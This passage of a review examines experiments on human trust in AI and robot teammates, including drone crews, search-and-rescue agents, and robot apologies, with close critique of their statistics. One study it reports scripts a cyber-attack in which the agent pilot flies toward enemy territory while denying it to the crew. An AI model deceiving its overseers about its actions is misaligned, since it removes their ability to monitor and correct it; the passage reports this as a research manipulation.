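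The findings on rank also need caution because players gave all six agents nearly the same score, between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7, when asked whether each had been a leader or a follower. Gall and Stanton reply that the question measured how the agent had behaved during the mission, and some players did mention the stars when explaining their choices. The human-like agents also differed in hair and eye colour, so players might have preferred one agent's face to another's. That can't explain the result for the machines, which were identical apart from their stars. The statistical analysis also appears to treat thousands of decisions by 31 people as independent of one another, which makes chance differences look more certain than they are.

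Earlier results conflict on whether people trust an agent more when it is more human-like. Gall and Stanton cite one experiment with the same game in which a more human-like agent gained no extra trust. In another they cite, on detecting patterns, people initially trusted a human-like agent less than a plain computer. Their own result supports the social-partner view, but the effect is modest and may depend on the task and the particular face.

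### Giving the agent more to decide

An agent can also have real authority to make decisions. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) gave each participant four simulated drones and varied how much the drones could decide. The analysis covered 41 people, who took part during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their average age was 24, and just over half had no experience with drones.

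The simulated drones flew themselves over a desert town and photographed the soldiers they detected. The team had to classify each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person then chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. Each participant played four five-minute missions, one at each level of authority. The drones were designed to miss two targets in every mission and to mislabel two others whenever they did the classifying.

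| Level | What the drones do after taking a photograph | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | People who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing; the person classifies the target | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Suggest a classification, which the person enters or overrides | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Fill in a classification, which the person confirms or changes | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
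| Veto | Classify and file the target; the person may change it later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Performance was significantly better, and workload and stress significantly lower, at the two higher levels than at the two lower ones. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. Rebensky and colleagues also counted how often people took their own photographs, treating this as a sign of distrust. The count was highest at the advice level, but the combined test of ratings and photographs narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The count is also hard to interpret, because taking a photograph requires spare time as well as doubt.

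Two features of the study could have hidden an effect on trust. All participants heard in advance that the drones would be about 90% reliable, so they started every mission with the same, roughly correct expectation. The researchers also removed six people whose trust ratings or numbers of photographs were far from the average, and these people may have been the ones who reacted most strongly.

The drones were equally accurate at the advice and consent levels, and the person made the final decision at both. At the advice level, a message reported that a drone "thinks" a soldier is friendly, and the person had to select the category. At the consent level, the drone had "marked" the soldier and the category was already selected. People identified four percentage points more targets at the consent level and rated its effectiveness 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 at the advice level. Rebensky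 and colleagues suspect that the word "thinks" made people wonder why the drone thought so. A simpler explanation is that the consent level saved clicks, which several participants mentioned.

Giving the drones more authority also made people less watchful, though they did not report more trust. They left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected as authority rose, most of all at the veto level. If the percentages are out of all 26 targets in a mission, drones at that level would have identified 22 targets (85%) correctly on their own. The average was 88.5%, so the person added only about one correct identification, although there were four errors to find.

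### Trust between strangers

Participants in these experiments had time to practise, but after an earthquake, a firefighter may have to start searching beside a robot that another brigade brought an hour ago. This requires swift trust, a term from research on temporary groups of people. *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming* (Haring, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the trust that members of a temporary group need to work together quickly when they have no shared history to judge each other by and are unlikely to work together again.

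Without experience of the partner, swift trust has to come from four other sources: the person's general readiness to trust, the setting, the partner's surface features (such as how a robot looks and moves), and "imported information", the knowledge that people bring with them. Imported information includes stereotypes about a category, such as an occupation, and assurances from a trusted third party, such as a certificate or membership of a respected group. For a robot, Webb and Hunt add people's past dealings with the organisation that provides it, such as the fire service or a branch of the armed forces. A firefighter may trust a model they have never seen because the fire service trusts it.

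Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied these sources in a former department store in Bristol in December 2023. They recruited 20 members of the public from the floor below, plus a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant wore a hard hat and searched about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots driven by two hidden experimenters.

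The participant scanned ten codes with a tablet. Five stood for safe valves and earned one point each. The other five stood for damaged pipes, which the participant could inspect only by calling one of the robots over and waiting while it pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds. This earned five points.

In interviews afterwards, participants described judging the robots by their appearance and by what they knew or assumed from elsewhere. One assumed that the university would not have brought people in if the machine might fail. Another had seen a demonstration, trusted the engineers who built the robots, and thought the robots looked like little Mars rovers. A third dismissed them as toys. No one suspected that two hidden people were driving the robots by remote control, so participants who credited the robots' performance to clever engineering were partly judging the drivers.

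Participants also developed preferences between two robots with identical hardware, and some were sure that one was faster. Participants completed more joint tasks with the blue robot than with the red one: 2.7 against 2.2 when communication worked throughout, and 3.2 against 1.2 when it did not. The blue robot happened to set off anticlockwise, and most participants went the same way because the demonstration had taken place on that side. Many said they had called whichever robot was nearest, which is a matter of convenience, but one described the nearby robot as part of the team. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) suggests that moving through a space together could itself help build trust, and proposes using such movement to predict trust.

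For half of the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes. These people sent about 35 messages during the search, compared with 12 in the other group, and reported lower trust at the end. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, then answered each call with a message that the robot was unavailable. Participants still came up with their own explanations. Some thought the robot was doing something more important, while others found it rude or selfish. One participant first suspected a signal fault, but began to doubt the robot's integrity after three or four failed calls. Milivojevic and colleagues do not report a significant rise in trust among those whose robots worked throughout, although a group of 11 is too small to rule one out.

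### Telling people what to expect

A briefing can replace some of these guesses with facts. Webb and Hunt recommend that, before a routine mission, teams learn what an agent can do and where it may fail. They give the example of a rescuer who thinks of a search robot as a loyal, well-trained dog and so expects far more than its simple control loop can deliver. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (2026) calls for similar briefings in simulated medical emergencies, covering the AI's role, scope and known limits.

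Webb and Hunt expect people to trust a robot more if they understand how it makes decisions. But a truthful briefing should sometimes reduce trust, since people who learn that a robot can't detect gas ought to stop relying on it for that. Statements made beforehand can also change trust whether or not they are informative. Webb and Hunt cite a 2023 experiment in which descriptions of a language-model chatbot affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found it. Gall and Stanton describe another in which people playing a transcription game trusted an artificial partner more if it came with a good reputation.

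Pharmer and colleagues tested a more detailed briefing. Working online, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from collisions, helped by a program that recommended turning left or right and was correct in 28 of 32 cases. Before starting, the students learned that the program was reliable but imperfect, and that it weighed safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. They followed the program more often and manoeuvred more safely than participants in an earlier experiment, who had complied 71% of the time with a program that was right 87% of the time.

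The briefing may not account for all of the increase in compliance, because the program had also changed. The earlier version ignored the rules of navigation, which favor right turns. People had followed it 89% of the time when it recommended a right turn but only 63% when it recommended a left turn. People should therefore comply more with a program that takes the rules into account, even if nobody explains it to them. To isolate the briefing's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that used the new program without hearing about its rules. A second experiment did make this kind of comparison and found no benefit from showing the program's confidence in each recommendation.

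An agent can also keep people informed during the mission. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people, mostly students, follow a four-legged robot to a supply drop in a virtual military mission. The robot's path and words were scripted. Participants first watched a video of the route and then completed a training run, in which half of them heard regular updates such as "Moving to location: crossing bridge". The updates made no difference to how trustworthy participants found the robot. Kox and colleagues think this is because participants already knew from the video what would happen.

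In the next run, the robot left the planned route without warning. It told half of the participants that the river had dried up and a faster way was available, and told the others nothing. Directly afterwards, those who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than the others did, because their ratings had stayed stable while the others' had dropped. The messages didn't increase workload or make people worse at their own task of counting suspicious barrels. The robot spoke in only one of the two conditions, so a voice alone might have helped, but the voice had made no difference during training.

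However, the extra trust was not calibrated to how the robot would perform. The shortcut brought the team in two minutes early for half of the participants, while for the rest the riverbed turned out to be quicksand and the mission failed. Everyone in the explanation group had heard the same sentence, so it protected trust both in a robot that was about to succeed and in one that was about to fail. Once participants knew the outcome, trust differed by 1.6 points between success and failure. This difference was larger than the one the explanation had made, and it was about as large with an explanation as without.

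### A language model as adviser

These agents could not answer questions. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026) used a working language model, though with only 13 participants from Oklahoma State University. Participants moved through a grid of rooms, unlocking doors and avoiding fire while looking for victims whose health was declining. They played two 15-minute missions with the model's help and one without. When they pressed a key, the model gave radio-style directions, either in one sentence or in a short briefing.

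With the model, participants scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but did not rescue significantly more victims in total. The key also showed the victims' health for five seconds, which participants could not see in the mission without help, so some of the improvement may have come from that display rather than the advice.

Eye tracking showed that the chat window drew people's gaze away from the map. Oveisi and Manjunatha report that novices followed the model's advice passively, while experts kept scanning the surroundings to check it. A program sorted participants into novices and experts by how they did on tests of visual search and of tracking moving objects, not by their experience in rescue. The model's effect on performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. The experiment didn't measure trust, so it shows how people used a language model in a mission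 but not what made them trust it.

### Trust without better performance

A human face, a friendly greeting, a sponsor's name and a good reputation can all raise trust or reliance without making the agent more capable. A junior rank may do the same, if Gall and Stanton's result holds up. Giving drones more authority improved the team's results, but reported trust stayed level. A designer who chose between these features using trust ratings would therefore keep the human face but see no reason to give the drones more authority.

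Extra reliance is not always harmful. Players in the air traffic game accepted only a fifth of the suggestions from a fairly accurate agent, so a face that made them accept more might have helped. But a face can also make people accept more suggestions from a bad agent. Suppose it raises acceptance from 20% to 28% whether or not the advice is right. Over 100 recommendations from an agent that is right 90% of the time, the person accepts about seven more good suggestions and one more bad one. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, the person accepts about five more good suggestions and three more bad ones. Gall and Stanton did not separate right advice from wrong in their analysis, so their data can't show whether the face helped.

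Experience may eventually correct a first impression, but a team formed for a single night's search may have only a few chances to learn which of the two agents it has. A good record and an informative briefing give people at least some way to tell the agents apart from the start, which a face does not.

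## Does trust belong to a pair or to the whole team?

Most of the ratings described so far came from one person judging one agent. A crew of two people and one agent involves four judgements, because each person has some trust in the agent and some in the other person. Measuring those four separately would be enough if trust belongs to pairs, but if it belongs to the team, a failure in one pair should change trust in the others. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at Arizona State University, who put artificial pilots, some of them people posing as software, into a simulated drone crew.

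### Three steps to a photograph

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the final report on a project that ran from 2011 to 2016, describes the task. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets. In the experiments with an artificial pilot, the three team members sit apart and can communicate only by typing messages. For each target, they follow the three steps already described. The navigator provides information, including any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then negotiate, and the photographer gives feedback.

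The drone keeps flying while the crew types, so a good teammate sends information before anyone asks for it. Cooke and colleagues call this pushing information, and they call asking for it pulling. The crew starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses some for missed targets, slow photography and time spent in a warning or alarm state.

### A program in the pilot's seat

Only one of the drone-crew experiments described here used an actual AI pilot. The pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates human mental processes such as retrieving memories. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It flew the drone and read and wrote chat messages without human help.

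Cooke and colleagues compared 30 crews with three kinds of pilot. In ten crews the pilot was the program, and in another ten it was a participant as new to the task as the other two members. In the last ten it was an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script to ask for and give information at the right moments. The 70 participants came from Arizona State University. The scores in the table are out of 1,000, and the last two rows are average counts of messages.

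| Measure | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Updates on members' own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Mission scores did not differ significantly between crews with the program and crews with a novice, but crews with the program were less efficient at each target. They also got worse between the first mission and the fifth, while the expert's crews improved. The researchers tested how crews coped with surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of coping were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the program. Crews with a novice and crews with the program did not differ detectably in how well they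 coped.

The program had done better in testing, averaging 889 over 120 runs in which simple software filled the other two seats. That was well above the novice pilots' 765, but with people in those seats the program averaged 608. Some of the trouble was technical. In four of the 50 missions the program stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers had to fill in estimated crew scores. But the program probably also lacks something needed for working with people that a test of flying skill doesn't measure.

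Cooke and colleagues think the missing part was anticipation. Novice crews went from asking 14.2 questions about each other's status in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth, presumably because teammates had learned to volunteer the answers. Expert crews showed a similar decline. Crews with the program asked 5.5 questions at the start and 5.8 at the end. They may never have learned to anticipate each other's needs, but they also asked very little from the start, which left less room for a decline. The program misinterpreted much ordinary English, so participants in these crews had to follow a template for their messages, which may have discouraged questions. A language model in 2026 would not need the template, so this part of the comparison is out of date.

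An earlier experiment in the same project changed only what people believed about the pilot. All 20 crews had a human participant as pilot, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in ten crews that the pilot was a computer. Performance was the same. People who thought the pilot was a computer were more likely to call it a good team member and to want the same pilot again, and they found the last mission less demanding. Afterwards, 90% of them said they had at some point suspected a human, although the question itself may have suggested the idea. The experiment measured liking rather than trust, but it gives no sign that the label "computer" alone turns a crew against a pilot that does its job.

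### A pilot that fails on schedule

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened to trust in 22 crews whose pilot failed at planned moments. The navigators and photographers were 44 students with an average age of 23. The researchers told them the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter who wrote with a restricted vocabulary like the earlier program's. Each crew flew ten missions in two long sessions, one or two weeks apart.

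The crews faced three kinds of trouble. In the first, a display shared by the pilot and photographer went wrong, and the crew had 400 seconds to get a good photograph anyway. In the second, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate where the team was in its work. Crews succeeded about 65% of the time with each of these. The third was a simulated cyber-attack in the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, which took over the pilot and made it fly towards enemy territory while denying it. Only 41% of the crews overcame the attack, although the experimenters had pointed out that location to the navigators during training.

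Participants answered 25 questions about trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54. McNeese and colleagues report the fall as significant, although the combined test across all the questions narrowly missed the usual threshold. They found this decline in crews at every level of performance, and suggest that people had time between sessions to think over their experience with the agent and form a poor opinion of it.

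The timing of the attack may also explain the fall in trust. The second questionnaire came at the end of the session in which the pilot had deceived the crew about its destination. Those ten minutes may have lowered trust more than the accumulated experience of ten missions did, but two measurements aren't enough to tell. Either way, a fall in trust was a reasonable response to the pilot's deception.

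People also trusted each other more than they trusted the agent. They were less comfortable giving the agent a critical task they could not monitor (2.67, against 3.63 for the human teammate), and they wished more strongly for a way to monitor it (4.18 against 3.30). The experiment with the mislabelled human pilots suggests that this difference in trust came more from the agent's behaviour than from its label, because those participants had been happy with a "computer" that flew competently.

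### Does distrust cause poor performance?

McNeese and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the crews into low, medium and high performers, based on mission score, efficiency at targets and the number of failures overcome. They left out two crews that scored well but overcame few failures. Their main finding is that trust in the agent was lowest in the low-performing crews.

The evidence for this is weak. The low-, medium- and high-performing crews differed significantly on only one statement about the agent, which was whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes in the task. Agreement averaged 3.31 in low-performing crews, 4.35 in medium ones and 3.79 in high ones, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. With 25 questions and three pairs of groups, there are 75 possible comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance alone. The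 high-performing crews also came to enjoy working with their pilot less between the sessions (from 3.19 to 2.55) and felt even less as if they were talking to a real person.

Performance was more clearly related to trust between the two people. Responses to five statements about the human teammate differed between low-, medium- and high-performing crews. For instance, the wish to keep an eye on the other person averaged 4.00 in low-performing crews, 3.40 in medium ones and 2.50 in high ones. A researcher who had asked only about the agent would have missed most of this pattern, which is a good practical reason to measure trust across the whole team.

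These results don't show whether distrust or poor performance came first. Distrust could slow a crew down if the navigator checks everything twice or the photographer withholds information. Poor results could also make members distrust each other. A third factor could cause both. For example, if a navigator sends muddled messages, the crew will miss photographs and the photographer will lose confidence in the navigator. The order of events can't settle the question, because the researchers grouped crews by their performance over all ten missions, including the four before anyone answered a question about trust. The 2019 paper says at one point that low trust causes performance problems, but elsewhere treats the direction as an open question. The journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), is more careful, describing trust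 as associated with performance and adding that trust may change over time regardless of performance.

A better test is to change trust deliberately and see whether performance changes too. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They gave each of 30 three-member crews one of three kinds of training before a series of missions with failures. The pilot was again someone working for the experimenters who posed as an autonomous agent. Calibration training emphasised the agent's shortcomings. Coordination training had one member exchange information at the right moments, in the hope that the rest of the crew would pick up the habit, as seemed to happen in crews with an expert pilot. The remaining crews received control training.

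After calibration training, people reported that their trust in the agent held up better over time, but their crews performed no better than the control crews. Coordination training did improve performance, with crews anticipating each other's needs more, photographing targets faster and overcoming more of the agent's failures. So better communication improved crews' performance but steadier trust alone did not, at least when the training was limited to one experiment. With 30 crews in three groups, a small benefit from calibration training could easily have gone unnoticed.

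The effect of calibration training on trust makes sense if people treat the agent as an instrument. Someone who already knows that the pilot misunderstands certain messages learns little from another such misunderstanding. Lee and See described the same pattern when people knew about an automated system's faults beforehand. But steady trust isn't always calibrated. If an attacker takes over the pilot, trust should collapse, and a crew that dismissed the strange messages as a familiar weakness would be in more danger than one that panicked.

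### An adviser for the whole team

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called ASIST, which included rescue missions in *Minecraft*. Unlike the drone pilot, the agents in these missions only gave advice, which they sent as text messages to one, two or all three of the players. The agents were working software, with no person secretly controlling them. They could see everything the players did, but did not know in advance where the victims were.

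Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions, about nine per mission, in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*. The same research group sorted the messages by content and, in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), related the share of each type to how well teams did in their second mission, pooling all six agents. The last column gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

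| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Five stabilised victims are waiting for transport | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes remain | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | Praise or encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Teams that received a larger share of useful facts scored higher. Those that received a larger share of encouragement scored lower and rescued fewer critically injured victims. These relationships are modest, with the share of encouragement accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores (r = −0.24).

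Some of the encouragement was plainly bad. In one 15-minute mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and another compliment 11 times. Williams and colleagues think such messages may have distracted people from the task. Bendell and colleagues add that generic praise is unrelated to how the team is doing and may have annoyed players enough that they tried less hard. They also suspect that encouragement from a disembodied program works differently from encouragement from a person.

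The figures fit other explanations too. The shares of all message types add up to 100%, so an agent that sends more praise devotes a smaller share of its messages to facts, and the praise itself may be harmless. Some agents also sent no encouragement at all, so the teams that received a lot of it may have had a worse adviser. Bendell and colleagues partly address this by comparing teams that had the same agent. For one agent, the correlation between encouragement and score was −0.56. For a second, more encouragement went with fewer rescues of critically injured victims. For a third, it went with a shorter delay between finding and evacuating victims, which is not obviously bad. The reported statistics imply only about 14 teams per agent, and the researchers examined many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons.

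The teams' behavior may even have shaped the agents' messages, because the agents reacted to what they saw. Players could place markers in the building to show teammates where victims and dangers were. When a larger share of one agent's messages were about markers, teams tended to place fewer of them (−0.60). The reminders might have discouraged players from placing markers, but it seems at least as likely that the agent sent more reminders to teams that were neglecting their markers. Encouragement would show the same negative relationship if an agent gave more of it to struggling teams.

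On a social-partner view, praise should have had a larger effect, although hearing the same sentence 38 times is hardly a fair test. The results fit the interaction view better, since the helpful messages gave someone information the team needed at that moment. But the two papers report performance, not trust, and the researchers could not individually analyse the messages that are most interesting for trust. In one of these, an agent told a player that "Green" had not removed any markers and suggested asking Green to do so. A player who receives such a message may think less of Green, or less of an agent that complains about colleagues.

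### When one member fails, who loses trust?

Trust can spread through a team for an entirely ordinary reason: people often can't tell who made the mistake. Suppose that the navigator spoils 5% of targets, the pilot 10% and the photographer 5%, independently of each other. The crew then misses

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.188,

or about 19% of its targets. A commander who knows these rates hears only that the crew has missed one. The probability that the pilot made an error on that target rises from 10% to 0.10/0.188, or about 53%. For the navigator it rises from 5% to about 27%, and for the photographer by the same amount. (The figures add up to more than 100% because two members can err on the same target.) If the commander isn't certain of the members' long-run error rates, the miss should lower trust in all three, although most likely only one of them was at fault. If the message log then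 shows that the pilot ignored a correct instruction, suspicion of the other two should return to 5%.

Three separate pairs will produce this sort of spillover whenever they share a result and can't see its cause, so it doesn't require trust to be a property of the team. Distrust should therefore spread when the source of a failure is hidden, and stay with one member when it is obvious. In the drone crews, where members sat apart and communicated by text, hidden causes might help to explain why people in low-performing crews also distrusted each other, though nobody has tested that explanation on those crews.

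When the agent failed conspicuously, distrust did not generally spread to the people. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, studied 30 drone crews that appear to be the same as in the training experiment. Participants rated their teammates after a first mission without failures and again after four missions with them. Trust in the agent fell, while trust between the two people tended to rise, perhaps because they had got through the difficulties together. However, the paper's general conclusion that trust between humans increased is inconsistent with its detailed results, in which the navigator trusted the photographer less after the failures.

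Bhatti and colleagues also counted how often people sent a teammate information without being asked, hoping that this could serve as a measure of trust. Between the two humans, trust and unprompted messages did tend to rise together, but the measure failed for the agent pilot. Navigators sent it more unprompted information during the troubled missions, although people trusted it less. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that the navigators were trying to control a machine that was behaving abnormally. People can evidently send unprompted information to supervise a teammate they distrust as well as to help one they trust, so a count of messages can't replace asking people whom they trust.

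Two experiments from 2026 reverse the roles, so that a person makes the mistake and an AI catches it. Neither involves a dangerous mission, and the participants receive help from the human-AI pair but aren't part of it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people recruited online planned a university timetable with a human adviser, shown through screenshots and scripted messages. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to check the plan, and some had an AI that monitored them automatically. In half of the groups, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The mistake was always found, and every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

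When the adviser worked alone, the mistake cut trust in the adviser from 85 to 64 out of 100. Participants with AI support also rated the AI, and the adviser and AI as a pair. Trust in the adviser fell in these groups too, but trust in the AI did not rise significantly after it caught the error. Trust in the pair fell on two of three questions, even though its safety check had worked.

People were also less willing to use the adviser again after a mistake. On a seven-point scale, their willingness dropped by 2.0 points when the adviser worked alone, 1.2 when the adviser called on the AI, and 0.6 when the AI monitored automatically. The differences between these drops were not significant, so they don't establish that having an AI as backup reduces the damage from an adviser's mistake. Kim and colleagues conclude that people continue to hold the human responsible, but they didn't ask about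 responsibility directly. Their AI was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether an AI's mistake would damage trust in the person who relied on it.

In a follow-up with a medical task, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. In half of the groups, the technician made two errors and then corrected them using a reference book or an AI. The researchers combined the results with those from the timetable experiment. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or, this time, in the pair. The evidence that a person's error harms trust in the pair is therefore weak.

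Trust did seem to spread in the other direction, from the AI to the person. In the medical task, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, compared with 4.6 when the technician worked alone and 5.0 when the technician asked the AI for help. These averages include both good and bad technicians, and the scan always succeeded in the end. Automatic monitoring apparently made the technician look more skilled, although the AI was doing the checking. The timetable experiment showed no such effect, so the effect may depend on what people expect of a profession.

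When a team has several agents, distrust of one might spread to the rest. In *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues, 2025), participants spent an hour on a simulated search and rescue mission with four autonomous agents, one of which violated their trust twice. The study compared five conditions, in which individual agents, the full team or nobody tried to repair the damage. Participants rated their trust throughout and wrote about the experience at the end. Their accounts had five themes: their emotions, changes in performance, who was to blame, the loss of trust, and whether they had expected the failure. These themes were strongly related and, together with individual differences, helped explain how much trust people lost.

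Whether one agent's failure should lower trust in the other three depends on what the agents have in common. It shouldn't if they work independently, like the automatic controllers in Lee and See's review. But if all four rescue agents run copies of the same software, a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and the rescuer should give little weight to reassurance from the other three. An agent that checks its colleague's work by a different method can give the rescuer real evidence, whether or not anyone apologizes.

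## Does an apology repair trust after an error?

The mountain patrol missions differed only in what the robot said after it missed the enemy. Kox and colleagues randomly assigned their 66 participants to four groups. A few moments after the players fought off the enemy, the robot told all of them, "The advice I gave you was wrong." One group heard nothing more. The other three also heard an expression of regret ("I am really sorry"), an explanation, or both. The explanation was that the robot had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon.

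Regret and explanation are the most common parts of apologies between people. In an older experiment on human apologies, each extra component made the apology more effective, so Kox and colleagues expected an apology with both to work best.

Players rated their trust in the robot after its first advice proved right, after the fight, and after the robot had spoken about its error and given its next advice. At the third rating, they did not yet know whether the new advice was correct. Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 out of 7, then rose to 4.44, so players regained about two-fifths of what they had lost. For each group, the last column of the table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a rise at least as large as the one observed.

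| What the robot said | Players | Probability under chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Admission only | 14 | 0.199 |
| Admission and explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Admission and regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Admission, explanation and regret | 18 | below 0.001 |

Trust clearly recovered only when the robot both expressed regret and explained the error. When it expressed regret without an explanation, the recovery narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial, and that the explanation helped only when the robot also said sorry.

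If that is right, the result is striking for the social-partner view, because the robot had made a detection error and one would expect information about detection to be the remedy. But the explanation may have been a poor one. Players can't tell in advance which enemies will be carrying an ally's weapon, so the explanation doesn't help them decide which all-clears to doubt. Some participants told the researchers afterwards that it had reassured them, while others had become uneasy at the thought that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities.

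### The groups differed before anyone apologized

After the fight but before any apology, trust was already significantly lower in the group that would hear the full apology than in the groups that would hear only regret or only an explanation. All the players had been through the same events up to that point, so the difference must have been due to chance.

This matters because chance differences tend to shrink when researchers measure again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A player's rating partly reflects a lasting opinion of the robot and partly passing influences, such as how badly the enemy startled them. A group with an unusually low average probably has more than its share of players whom those passing influences pushed down. Its average will tend to move back towards the others even if the robot says nothing. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions,

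expected later gap = *r* × earlier gap,

where *r* is the correlation between players' ratings on the two occasions. Suppose the group starts 0.8 points below the rest and *r* is 0.6. The gap should shrink to 0.48 points, which gives the group an extra gain of 0.32 points that has nothing to do with the apology. Kox and colleagues don't report *r*, so the real figure could be smaller or larger. But 0.32 is a lot in an experiment where the average player regained 0.43.

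The final ratings also give little support for the apology. Players who heard the full apology trusted the robot less than players who heard only the admission, although no two groups differed significantly. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that the result is ambiguous and base their conclusion on how steeply trust rose. Their main statistical test of regret is significant (p = 0.025), but it covers all three ratings, so it also reflects differences in how far trust fell before the apology. A better test would have compared the final ratings of players who were equally distrustful after the fight.

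The experiment also had no group in which the robot stayed silent about its error. Admitting the error is arguably already an apology, since it acknowledges responsibility. The experiment therefore tests whether regret and explanation add anything to an admission, but it can't show whether the admission itself helped.

Players' willingness to follow advice dropped after the error, and neither regret nor explanation had a detectable effect on it, so this measure doesn't support the claim. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox's doctoral dissertation (2025), describes the question as having seven points rather than six, which would explain the reported average of 6.09, an impossible result on a six-point scale.

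The choice of advice may have hidden an effect of the apology. The robot had wrongly told players that the way was clear, but its next advice was a warning to take shelter. A robot that misses enemies doesn't necessarily raise false alarms, so a sensible player could distrust its all-clears and still obey its warnings. Players never heard another all-clear after the apology, although that is where repairing trust would matter most.

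### Soldiers, civilians and a drone that admits doubt

A later experiment did compare an apology with silence. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) planned a virtual-reality mission but had to run it online as a series of videos because of Covid-19 restrictions. Participants watched about five minutes of first-person footage of a search through two abandoned buildings. A small, insect-like drone flew ahead and reported on each floor in prerecorded messages. The researchers used the same procedure with 64 civilians aged 18 to 30, recruited through social media and survey sites, and 65 Dutch military personnel, all men, aged 20 to 49.

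On the first floor of each building, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle. On the second floor, it reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then came upon either a thief, who ran away, or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. The drone then told half of the participants that its camera signal or object detection had been faulty and that it was sorry to have put them in danger, while it said nothing to the other half. On the third floor, it again reported that the way was clear, and participants gave their final trust rating before finding out whether this was true.

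Each participant also worked with two kinds of drone, one in each building. One gave only advice, and the other added a certainty level, such as danger detected "with 80% certainty". Participants rated their trust from 1 to 6.

| Result | Civilians | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error, after it and at the end | 4.45, 2.73, 3.29 | 4.19, 2.71, 3.43 |
| Average trust with and without stated certainty | 3.62 and 3.36 (significant) | 3.54 and 3.35 (significant) |
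| Did stated certainty soften the fall in trust? | Yes | Not detectably (p = 0.092) |
| Did the apology improve recovery? | Yes, 0.80 points against 0.34 | Not detectably (p = 0.174) |

People in both samples trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. This also softened the effect of the error, but only among civilians, and the apology helped only civilians too. Neither measure strengthened the other in either sample.

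The civilian result is better evidence that apologies repair trust than the mountain patrol result. The two groups of civilians did not differ significantly in trust after the error (a gap of 0.29 points), but by the end the group that received an apology trusted the drone 0.74 points more. Trust also rose by 0.34 points without an apology, perhaps because nothing else went wrong on the way to the third floor. Without that comparison, a researcher might have credited the apology with the full 0.80-point rise in the other group.

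It is harder to say which part of the message helped repair trust, because the drone expressed regret, explained itself and admitted an error all at once. On the instrument view, the explanation should, if anything, have lowered trust, because nobody said that the camera was working again. But the message showed that the drone had noticed its mistake, which silence would not have done. A viewer who has just walked up to a smoking bomb might reasonably worry more about a drone that seems unaware of its mistake. A recorded apology makes noticing a mistake look easy, but Kox points out that real systems have difficulty recognising their own failures, and that a system able to do so probably wouldn't make them.

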